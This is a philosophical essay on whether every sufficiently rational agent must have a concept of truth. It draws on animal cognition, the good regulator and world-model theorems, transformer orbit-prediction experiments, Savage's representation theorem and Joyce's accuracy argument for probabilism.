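# Whether Every Sufficiently Rational Agent Needs a Concept of Truth

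## What the question asks

A concept of truth is, roughly, whatever lets a thinker take a claim to be true or false, or a belief to be right or mistaken. Adult humans have one. The question is whether they could reason and act as well without it and, more generally, whether any sufficiently rational agent must have one. Philosophers have defended both answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* quotes Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language and mind, as claiming that without this concept we would have no concepts at all. Paul Horwich, a philosopher who thinks there is rather little to say about truth, explains the concept through the way people use the word "true". Asay concludes in *TRUTH* that, on this account, a speaker with no such word would lack the concept, however clever the speaker was.

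Some agents do seem to need a concept of truth. *Explaining without language*, a blog post on explanation in animals, imagines early humans who cannot yet speak. A scout finds game and shows the others where it is by pointing and mime. The hunting party goes there and finds nothing. The scout then leads everyone back to a landmark and indicates that he took a wrong turn there. He has no word for truth, but his actions are hard to make sense of unless he can think that he was wrong.

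Foraging honeybees can correct for a detour, and nothing in their behaviour requires the thought that they went the wrong way. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) sent bees through tunnels that forced them off their line to a food source. On leaving the tunnel, the bees immediately turned towards where the food should have been, as they would if they kept a running total of their own movements. Individual bearings varied considerably, but the group's bearings centred on the right one.

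### Four requirements

People who disagree about the scout and the bee often have different inner conditions in mind. The least demanding is *tracking*, which means having internal states that vary reliably with how the world is, whether or not the agent can think about that match. The bee's estimate of its position is such a state.

*Truth-evaluable belief* requires more, namely a state that guides inference and action and has content that can be true or false. The line between the two is harder to draw than it looks. In his *Preface of second edition of Rationality* (1986), Bennett recalls asking himself in 1963 why an amoeba that oozes away from a drop of acid does not show that it thinks there is acid on that side. He had no answer, and spent the summer working one out in writing. A common reply is that a belief has to combine with other states. Someone who believes that there is acid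 to the south will go south if she needs acid, and will stop avoiding the south when she learns that somebody has mopped up the acid. An amoeba with one fixed response has no other states for the supposed belief to combine with. Asay draws a related line based on content, between having an idea of white snow and thinking that snow is white, because only the thought can be true or false. Philosophers call belief a *propositional attitude*, a mental state directed at a claim. Hoping and fearing that it will rain are other examples.

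To grasp the *appearance–reality distinction* is to understand that how things are can differ from how one takes them to be. This understanding is the weakest thing philosophers usually call a concept of truth, and the scout seems to have it. It is not obvious that an agent needs it to have beliefs, or even to change them. A dog that expects food in its bowl and finds the bowl empty has replaced a false belief with a true one, but it may never have thought that it was mistaken.

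The scout still lacks a *truth predicate*, a general device, in language or thought, for calling claims true, including claims one cannot list. For example, a juror who missed half the testimony can use one to say that everything the witness said was true.

*Valuing truth* is different from all of these. It means wanting true beliefs for their own sake, rather than just having them or needing them for other ends. A skilled liar must understand the difference between true and false, but may care about truth only when it is useful to him. An argument that rational agents must have a concept of truth therefore doesn't show that they will value truth.

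These conditions differ by definition, but some of them may always occur together in actual minds. Asay, for example, argues that any creature with truth-evaluable beliefs already has the concept of truth.

### Property, concept and word

The question is about the concept of truth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from the property that all true claims share and from words such as "true", "correct" and "wrong". Thinkers use the concept when they have thoughts involving truth, as when someone hopes that a scientist's optimistic forecast will turn out to be true. The claim that Morocco is north of Liberia has the property, and would have it even if nobody had ever thought about truth. People can have the concept without knowing the nature of the property, just as they could think about water for millennia without knowing that it was H₂O.

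What connects the three is the *truth schema*:

> The claim that p is true if and only if p.

Replacing "p" with any claim gives an instance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* uses a German example: what "Schnee ist weiss" expresses is true if and only if snow is white. The left side is about truth, while the right side is only about snow. Almost everyone accepts such instances, but people disagree over how much they leave out about truth.

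On the correspondence theory, a claim is true when it corresponds to a fact. Having the concept of truth would then presumably involve some grasp of how claims relate to the world, which sounds like a serious intellectual achievement. *Deflationism* is the view that there is nothing to say about truth beyond the truth schema and the usefulness of the word "true". If so, an agent without the concept would lack a useful device, but it is less clear why rationality as such should demand it.

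The answer depends just as much on whether an agent can have the concept of truth without a word for it. Asay imagines a community whose language has no truth predicate. Its members agree with each other by repeating each other's words, so they cannot endorse a remark if they have forgotten what it was. Otherwise they do well, and some of them are expert quantum physicists. For Horwich, having the concept means being disposed to accept instances of the schema, so these physicists lack it. On his view, if such physicists are possible, they are rational agents without a concept of truth, and the answer to the main question is no. Asay thinks it more plausible that they have the concept and lack only the word, since they form beliefs, deny things, and can tell science from make-believe. Both sides agree on what the physicists can do, and much of their disagreement is over which of those abilities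 should be called a "concept of truth". This is the main reason for asking about each requirement separately.

### How rational is sufficiently rational

"Rational" has at least three relevant meanings. In one, an agent is rational if its choices cohere. Economists and decision theorists usually mean this, and their standard model is an agent that maximises *expected utility*, the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Coherence does not require sensible goals or good information.

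An agent may also be rational in the sense that it achieves many different goals in many surroundings. Biologists have found reasons to doubt that this kind of success requires coherence. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a commentary on work by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, describes animals that occasionally take an action with a poorer yield to check whether their surroundings have changed. These choices look inconsistent but serve the animals well. The commentary also reports that satisfying the economists' axioms is not sufficient for adaptive behaviour.

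On the most demanding reading, a rational agent can examine and correct its own reasoning. Suppose someone believes a wall is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. She now knows that her reason for the belief was bad, although she has no evidence that the wall isn't red. A rational person takes this into account. An agent that can do so already seems close to distinguishing appearance from reality, so it is easy to answer yes on this reading. The harder question is whether rationality understood as coherence or success would also require that distinction.

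### Four kinds of "must"

The word "needs" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that having a concept of truth is part of what it is to think, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. It could mean that we can prove from assumptions about choice that a rational agent has the concept. It could mean that learning or natural selection favours agents that have it, so that agents without it become rare. Or it could mean only that every rational agent examined so far has had it. An argument for one of these claims supports the others much less than one might expect.

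Transitivity is a good example because the facts about it are fairly clear. An agent's choices are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose an agent gives each option a fixed value u and always takes the option with the higher value. If u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C), then u(A) > u(C). This proves that the agent cannot have circular preferences, and no observation of animals could overturn the proof.

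*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that natural selection need not favour transitive choosers. An animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can violate transitivity, because an option in front of it may soon disappear or a better one may soon come back, and what is on offer now can be a clue to what will be on offer next. The value of taking an item then depends on what else is available. A summary from the University of Bristol, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, describes a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different lengths of time to renovate, so even if house B is a better purchase than house A when only those two are for sale, the arrival of house C can make A the best purchase. The proof is still valid, but its premise that a well-adapted chooser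 gives each option a fixed value regardless of the others does not hold.

Animals' choices are only sometimes consistent. In the experiment reported in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), fifteen bees chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of sugar water they held. Twelve made choices that fixed values could explain. The other three preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. These three may be less odd than they look. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* stresses that an option's value also depends on the chooser's state, and a hungry animal and a full one can reasonably choose differently.

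Arguments about truth have the same gaps. Even if believing anything involves a concept of truth, it doesn't follow that selection favours believers over simpler creatures that only track their surroundings. And if every human language had a word for "true", a very different mind might still manage without the concept.

### Six test cases

This report tests the arguments on six agents, some real and some idealised. In the table, "yes" means that the agent, as ordinarily described, clearly meets the requirement, and "no" means that it clearly does not.

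| | Tracking | Truth-evaluable belief | Appearance–reality distinction | Truth predicate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | yes | disputed | no | no |
| Foraging bee | yes | disputed | disputed | no |
| Chimpanzee | yes | disputed | disputed | no |
| Three-year-old child | yes | yes | disputed | disputed |
| Ideal Bayesian reasoner | disputed | yes | disputed | not built in |
| Language model | disputed | disputed | disputed | yes in words, disputed in thought |

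A thermostat has a part that varies with the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A few philosophers have called the state of that part a belief about the temperature. Most would say that a thermostat, like an amoeba, has no beliefs.

The doubt is more serious for the bee. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes bees that gave up a feeder once it had run dry and followed the dances of two other bees, which signalled a new site at the same distance but 30 or 60 degrees away. Tracking is enough to explain this if a bee simply flies out the dance as an instruction. But if the bee fits the message into its own memory of the landscape, it is doing something closer to inference, which strengthens the case for belief. Discover's *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices* (2013), which bears on whether bees register their own uncertainty, reports an experiment in which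 bees tended to opt out of hard choices between reward and punishment. They may have sensed that they did not know, or they may just have learned that certain displays tend to end badly.

Few people who watch chimpanzees doubt that they have beliefs, though anyone who thinks belief requires language must deny it. The dispute is over whether chimpanzees and three-year-old children understand error. Psychologists study this in children with false-belief tasks, in which a child has to say or show where somebody will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Asay notes that children usually pass the standard version at about four, but he denies that they acquire the concept of truth only then. The task tests whether a child can spot a mistake in somebody else's belief, and Asay thinks children can tell true from false in their own case earlier. A three-year-old can also say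 that a remark is wrong, but it is much less clear whether this amounts to a general way of calling claims true.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner is a theoretical agent whose *credences*, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, obey the laws of probability. It revises them by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence. The contents of its credences can be true or false, though a credence of 0.7 is itself neither. Its credences may still match the world poorly if it started with strange ones and has seen little evidence. If it gives rain a credence of 0.7, it gives no rain 0.3, but it is debatable whether it thereby recognises that it might be wrong or merely has two credences about the weather. The textbook version has no credences about which of its own claims are true unless someone adds claims of that kind to those it considers.

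A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its strengths and weaknesses are roughly the opposite of the bee's. It uses the word "true" fluently, including in sentences about claims that nobody has listed. But it may not meet even the least demanding requirement, that its internal states track the world, because they may track only what people have written about the world.

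## Accurate models and successful action

Several researchers have tried to prove that any agent that achieves enough different goals must have an accurate model of its surroundings. If they are right, an agent that is rational in the sense of succeeding widely must meet the tracking requirement, the least demanding of the four, whether or not it must also meet the other three.

### The good regulator theorem

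The claim has roots in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators, which respond to disturbances in a system to keep the outcome steady. One example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The wind and the bird's angle vary from shot to shot, and something in the hunter's brain must vary with them for him to keep hitting.

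They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the same thing happens every time and rises as outcomes become more varied. A hunter who always missed would also score zero, so entropy measures steadiness rather than getting what one wants. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy responds to each state of the system in one fixed way, so its responses are a function of the system's states.

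The proof is short. Suppose that in the same state a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never produces different outcomes in the same state. If it uses several responses in one state, they all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one.

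This is much weaker than the claim in the title. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a "model" of the system. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they call these unnecessarily complex. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that the definition of an internal model is loose enough to cover systems that don't use one.

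John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the slogan that every good regulator must model its system false if making a model means reconstructing the system's variables from information about them. The 1970 proof lets the regulator respond to the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied its input would count as a model. In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator gets some data, stores part of what it has learned, and later gets more data that determine which of many possible decisions it faces. To save memory, it stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally.

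Suppose the early data make rain 60 percent likely on one day and 70 percent likely on another. If the only later decision is whether to take an umbrella, and taking one is worthwhile whenever rain is more likely than not, the regulator can store "probably rain" on both days. If it may also be offered a bet that is worth taking only when rain is more than 65 percent likely, it has to store something different on each day. Wentworth assumes that the possible decisions are varied enough to require this for any two cases with different probabilities. Because of this variety, what the regulator stores corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the system's states given the early data, which makes it a much better candidate for a model.

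### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. A *world model* here is information in an agent that lets one predict what will happen in its environment after each action.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and from any state it has a chance of reaching any other through some sequence of actions. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and it does not change over time. The model has to represent these *transition probabilities* accurately.

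Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and alert her. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives an action for any goal and any history of events. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 percent of the time. The proof does not assume coherent preferences, so it concerns rationality in the sense of success, not coherence.

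For any such agent with n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues show that the policy alone determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with

> |p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The permitted error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or its goals become deeper. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception. For a one-in-a-thousand transition, a perfect agent at depth 101 can have an error of about 0.0045, more than four times the transition's probability, so it might treat the event as impossible.

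### Recovering a probability from choices

The proof is largely a procedure for extracting the model. For example, a robot might face a door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. A questioner who doesn't know this figure can get it from the robot as follows.

1. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. Either it pushes as its first action and the door then opens at most k times in ten further pushes, or it waits as its first action and the door then opens more than k times in ten pushes.
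2. Look only at the first action, which reveals the alternative that the robot is pursuing.
3. Start with k = 0 and raise k by one each time, until the first action changes from waiting to pushing. Call that value k*.
4. Estimate the door's probability as (k* − ½)/10.

The laws of probability fix the chances of the two alternatives, and a perfect agent takes the better one.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | First action |
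| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | wait |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | wait |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | wait |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | push |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | push |

The robot switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 0.25. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, it would switch at 30, and the estimate would be 0.295. The estimate is less precise if the robot is less reliable. If δ is 0.5, the robot may switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate may be anything from 0.15 to 0.35. All the information comes from the robot's first moves, so the questioner doesn't have to watch it push the door ten times.

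Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent that has one, but only the proof supports the claim that every general agent has one.

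### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, if δ is below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that flips a fair coin between two alternatives is guaranteed at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n.

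Cifuentes also found a better method for agents that do not randomise. The goal in the door example covers 1,024 orders of openings and failures, but his method needs only goals with two alternatives that each specify a single sequence, such as one opening against several failures in a row. A perfect robot at our door prefers three failures in a row (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) to one opening (0.30), but it prefers one opening to four failures in a row (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). These two preferences show that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer sequences, the error falls in proportion to log n/n. At n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, that is about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. The method improves on the original only for imperfect agents, because the original already has an error of order 1/n for perfect ones. It has not been proved for agents that randomise or cannot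 see everything.

The result for hidden states seems to imply, oddly, that an agent to which every state looks the same must still know how its world works. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof set no time limit, so after the right first action the agent can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door ten times. It needs the right probability to choose that first action, but it never needs to know where it is, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The proof therefore doesn't require the agent to track its state, as a foraging bee does when it keeps a running estimate of its position. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing would not need the true probabilities either.

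A theorem that Richens and Everitt published in 2024 concerns agents that keep succeeding when their environment changes. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that adapts to a large enough set of such changes must have learned what causes what. This is more than an agent needs to know in an unchanging environment. Suppose that pressing a button usually sets off both a lamp and a siren. To pursue goals that involve them, an agent needs to know only how often each combination occurs. If somebody then removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp was triggering the siren or the siren was triggering the lamp.

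### Does the agent represent the world?

These theorems show that someone could extract a model from the agent's policy. That the agent represents its world is a further claim, and the example of a giant lookup table gives reason to doubt it. An agent could have a table with an entry for every goal and every history, and do nothing except look up its next action. If the entries are good enough, the table satisfies the theorem, and the questioner can recover the door's probability from it. But no entry is about the door's probability, and the agent never combines one piece of information with another. On the common view that beliefs must combine with other states, the agent has no beliefs about the door.

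Nobody could build such a table for an interesting environment. With 20 states and five actions, there are up to 10²⁰ histories of ten steps, and each would need an entry for every goal. Real agents have to compress, and the most natural way to compress so many good decisions is to store the facts they depend on. I think this is a good reason to expect representations in real agents, but it depends on limited memory, which plays no part in the 2025 theorem. Wentworth's version does take into account how much an agent has to store, but it only requires the stored item to differ whenever the probabilities differ, so arbitrary labels would be enough.

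Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but does not prove that the agent uses the model or show what the agent knows. They do establish a dependence between successful agents and their environments. If the door had opened on 60 percent of pushes, an agent with the same policy would have failed at some of its goals. This is a limited kind of tracking, because the table's entries would stay the same if the hinges rusted. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the probabilities never change.

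Success at one narrow goal is weak evidence that an agent has an accurate model. Suppose a robot only ever faces the choice in the row for k = 3, and always pushes. If it is perfect, one can infer only that the door opens on at most about 35 percent of pushes. A robot that pushed by reflex, and had never registered anything about doors, would do equally well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour could arise like this, without internal models, because an agent can consult the world itself. The theorems contradict his view only for agents with many goals. In some simulations of evolution, described in a later section, changing goals also favour accurate perception.

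Agents with only one-step goals need even less. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect agent's policy for such goals puts no limits on the transition probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state next. Its choices are compatible with a world in which every action has the same effects, where any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. For example, a robot could always pick whichever of two doors is more likely to open without any information about how often either one opens.

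### Predicting orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether accurate prediction leads to learning the mechanism behind what is predicted. They simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws and recorded the positions as long sequences. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

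To find out what the network had learned, they measured its *inductive bias*, meaning the patterns a learner relies on when the data don't settle the answer. They repeatedly trained the network a little further on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on Newtonian quantities, such as relative position, velocity and mass. They then checked how well its answers for one stretch of orbit predicted its answers for another, and compared the result with that of an ideal learner given those quantities. A network that organised orbits in Newton's way would have matched the ideal learner, but this one resembled it only weakly.

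Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on a planet at each point. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them was a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used. In similar tests on the board game Othello, networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the state of the board.

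I don't think this is a counterexample to the world-model theorem. The network had a single task and did badly when the tasks became more varied, as one would expect of a system without a general model. The two papers also define "world model" differently. For Richens and colleagues, a world model consists of accurate probabilities for the next state, and a network that predicts the next position well already has something close to that. Vafa and colleagues require the network to organise its inputs by the quantities in a particular theory. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term for very different things, and that some would even say a policy implicitly contains a world model.

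The failure also came partly from how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original set-up cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network no information about which bins were close together. The network never fully learned this, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters in its internal map. Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then predicted by fitting an ellipse to the whole past orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

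Transformers can therefore learn Newton's mechanics from orbits, and the pessimistic reading of the 2025 result was too strong. The comparison also shows that a successful prediction reveals little about how a system made it. A system can correctly predict the next position in an orbit using either ellipses or forces, and only other tasks, such as calculating a force, distinguish the two methods. Success requires accuracy about whatever makes a difference to the agent's tasks. For a general agent that may be a great deal, but it need not include the mechanism that a physicist would name.

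### Being wrong without a concept of error

None of these results requires an agent to grasp the distinction between appearance and reality. The door's chance of opening is a fact about the door, so an agent can be right about that chance without any information about its own accuracy.

Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong. The procedure then recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. A robot whose model gave the door a 60 percent chance of opening on each push would switch at six openings instead of three. An observer who knew how often the door really opened could tell that the robot was mistaken. The robot can be mistaken without having the distinction between appearance and reality that the observer needs to recognize the mistake.

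Agents can even correct errors without a concept of truth. Conant and Ashby describe a centre in a cow's brain that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. They call this regulation "error-controlled", but the error is the gap between the blood's temperature and its normal level, not between the temperature and what the cow takes it to be. Similarly, a thermostat whose sensor reads too high will keep a room too cold for years, because it responds only to the gap between the reading and the setting.

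The theorems come closest to the distinction when an agent's own instruments are part of its environment. Suppose the robot sees only a gauge, which sometimes shows "closed" when the door is open, and its goals include getting the door open while the gauge shows "closed". If it does well enough at all such goals, Cifuentes's extension implies that one could work out from its policy how often the gauge is wrong. The robot would then carry information about mismatches between the gauge and the door. But it could treat them as two objects that usually agree, like the lamp and the siren. To grasp that it might itself be wrong, the robot would also have to treat the reading, or the estimate it bases on the reading, as its own view of the door.

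## Degrees of belief and accuracy

The world-model theorems assume that an agent succeeds, whereas decision theorists have more often assumed that its choices are coherent. Some decision theorists have argued that such an agent must have credences that obey the laws of probability. If they are right, a coherent agent has truth-evaluable beliefs.

### What Savage proved

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described an agent choosing between acts whose outcomes depend on unknown facts, such as whether it will rain. He put several conditions on its preferences. They must be transitive, for example. And if two acts have the same outcome in dry weather, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet all his conditions, there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that the agent always prefers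 the act with the higher expected utility,

> Σ p(s) × u(outcome of the act if s),

where s runs over the possibilities. Only one p fits the agent's preferences, and only the zero point and the unit of u remain open.

The probabilities come from comparing bets. Suppose somebody is about to draw one of a hundred tickets, numbered 1 to 100, and the agent doesn't care which ticket a prize depends on. It prefers a bet that wins the prize if it rains to one that wins if the number is 69 or lower, but it prefers a bet on 71 or lower to the bet on rain. Its credence in rain is then between 0.69 and 0.71.

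Coherence doesn't guarantee tracking. Savage's agent only has to be consistent, so its choices reveal at most its own opinion, and it may be 0.7 confident of rain every day of a long drought. A similar procedure recovered the door's real chance of opening from a robot's first moves because that robot had to succeed.

### Choosing as if

It is controversial whether the choices reveal even an opinion. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that Savage's kind of theorem shows only that one *can* describe the agent as maximising expected utility. That description may still be false, since one can also describe a bank machine as a tireless human teller.

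Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the credences he had before the blow, which he no longer has. They argue that ruling out such a mind requires an extra assumption about how belief, desire and preference must be connected, which the theorem cannot supply.

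Lyle Zynda made a related point in 2000. Suppose we describe confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each probability by nine and adding one. A credence of 0.7 in rain becomes 7.3, and 0.3 in no rain becomes 3.7. These add up to 11, but certainty is 10, so the new numbers break the laws of probability. If the agent subtracts one from each number, multiplies the result by the outcome's utility, and adds up the products, the total is always nine times the expected utility. It therefore ranks acts in the same order as expected utility does. The agent's choices fit both descriptions equally well, so they don't establish that it really has probabilities.

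Realists about credence think that credences are psychological states, not just a way of summarising choices. They can reply that Zynda's numbers describe the same state on another scale, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperature. *Probabilistic* then describes the structure of the agent's confidence, which can be written down in many ways. Realists who give this reply should also explain when two descriptions are equivalent. *Realism and representations in decision theory* tries to do so, arguing that without such an explanation it is unclear what a probabilistic description of credences means.

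The reply works well for a change of scale but not for Holmes. The blow changes which plan he considers dangerous, and no rescaling removes that difference. Realists therefore need evidence besides choices, and there is plenty to look for. Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs also affect fear, anger and memory, which can interfere with action. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Meacham and Weisberg favour treating credence as a theoretical notion that grows out of everyday talk of confidence, and leaving psychologists to find out how it works.

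If they are right, proving that all rational agents meet Savage's conditions would not prove that all such agents have beliefs that can be true or false. A giant lookup table could contain a coherent set of choices.

### The accuracy argument

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, starts from credences instead of choices. He wanted to show that they should obey the laws of probability. The traditional argument, the *Dutch book* argument, is that someone whose credences break those laws will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Critics had objected that a loss of money has nothing to do with whether one's beliefs fit the facts. Joyce's argument is about fit alone:

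1. A credence is an estimate of a truth-value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Estimates can be better or worse without being exactly right. If a baseball player gets five hits, it is better to have estimated three than nine.
2. A rational agent must judge her credences by their accuracy, that is, by how close they are to the truth-values, and must strive for credences that are as accurate as possible in her best judgement.
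3. Any reasonable measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions. One is that moving a single credence closer to the truth-value always helps. Another is that an even compromise between two different, equally inaccurate sets of credences is less inaccurate than either.
4. On any such measure, if a set of credences breaks the laws of probability, some other set obeys them and is more accurate in every possible world.
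5. So it is irrational to have credences that break the laws of probability.

Step 4 is a theorem, and a small case shows how it works. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. The penalty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) is the sum of the squared errors. (Joyce's version takes the average, which halves the figures.)

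| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

She could have been more accurate whatever the weather did, and she can work this out without looking outside.

The reason is geometrical. If we plot credences p and q in a claim and its negation as the point (p, q) on a plane, the possible truth-values are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the line between them. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both corners. By Pythagoras' theorem, this move reduces the squared distance to each corner by (p + q − 1)²/2, which is 0.02 when both credences are 0.6.

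Although the argument shows that every incoherent agent could be more accurate, coherent credences can still be very inaccurate. If it rains, someone with credences of 0.01 in rain and 0.99 in no rain has an inaccuracy score of about 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent person.

### How to measure inaccuracy

The result depends on squaring the errors. If we add up their absolute sizes instead, both rows of the table have a total error of 1. With three claims of which exactly one is true, absolute error can even favor an incoherent agent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, a coherent agent gives each claim a credence of 1/3 and has a total error of 4/3. An agent who gives each claim a credence of 0 has a total error of only 1, even though one of the claims must be true and she is certain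 that all three are false.

Joyce's condition on compromises excludes absolute error, but his defence of the condition is weak. He argues that if a change in one's credences fails to improve accuracy, a further change of the same size in the same direction shouldn't improve it either. This rules out getting worse and then better, but not staying equally inaccurate throughout, as happens with absolute error when two credences move from 0.5 each to 0.6 each and then to 0.7 each. Maher made this objection in *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, where he also rejected another of Joyce's conditions and concluded that the vindication fails without them.

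Most defenders now rely on a different condition. Under an acceptable measure of inaccuracy, someone who is 0.7 confident of rain should expect 0.7 to be the most accurate credence to have. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error doesn't, because it would lead her to expect certainty of rain to be most accurate. The condition is strong enough to prove the theorem, and it also ensures that, for any coherent credences, no alternative is more accurate in every world. But it guarantees only that people with coherent credences will expect their own credences to be the most accurate. Critics ask why coherent credences should get this guarantee before anyone has shown that credences ought to be coherent.

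Accuracy also doesn't support every kind of consistency. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, a false belief loses 9, and having no opinion scores 0. Believing something then raises one's expected score whenever one is more than 90 percent sure of it. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99 percent likely to lose. Someone who believes of every ticket that it will lose has 99 true beliefs and one false one, so she is guaranteed 90 points. She knows that her beliefs cannot all be true, but she would score 0 if she gave them all up.

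### Where truth comes in

The theorem in step 4 applies even to someone who doesn't care about truth. Bruno de Finetti and Savage had already used the squared-error version to describe a miser who gets a dollar for announcing a number for each of several claims, then pays back a penalty once the facts are known. On Joyce's averaged scale, announcing 0.6 for both a claim and its negation costs her 26 cents whichever is true, while announcing 0.5 for both costs 25, so she will avoid incoherent numbers to keep more of the money.

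Step 2 makes truth a goal by requiring a rational agent to judge her credences by their accuracy. Taken literally, this means she has to think of her credences as hers, compare them with how things are, and prefer a closer match. An agent who does this distinguishes appearance from reality and may well value truth. But Joyce assumes rather than proves that rational agents do this, so an opponent who thinks that some rational agents have no concept of truth can reject the premise.

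On a more modest reading, only the theorist uses the concept of truth. A meteorologist can score a forecasting program by squared error and adjust it until its forecasts are coherent and fairly accurate. The program makes forecasts about rain but none about its own forecasts, and it meets this standard without grasping it. The mathematics still holds on this reading, and incoherent credences are still defective, but the reading does not support the claim that the agent needs a concept of truth.

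An agent can score her own credence in rain without using the word "true". For a credence of c, the penalty is (1 − c)² if it rains and c² if it doesn't. She needs the word, or something equivalent, only to apply the rule to all her credences at once.

Joyce lists several possible grounds for the view that full beliefs should aim at truth. On one of them, an attitude doesn't count as a belief unless its holder is committed to regarding it as successful if and only if its content is true. Joyce can stay neutral because his argument works on any of them. But the choice matters a lot for who needs a concept of truth, because on the ground just described, anyone with beliefs is already committed to a view about what makes them succeed.

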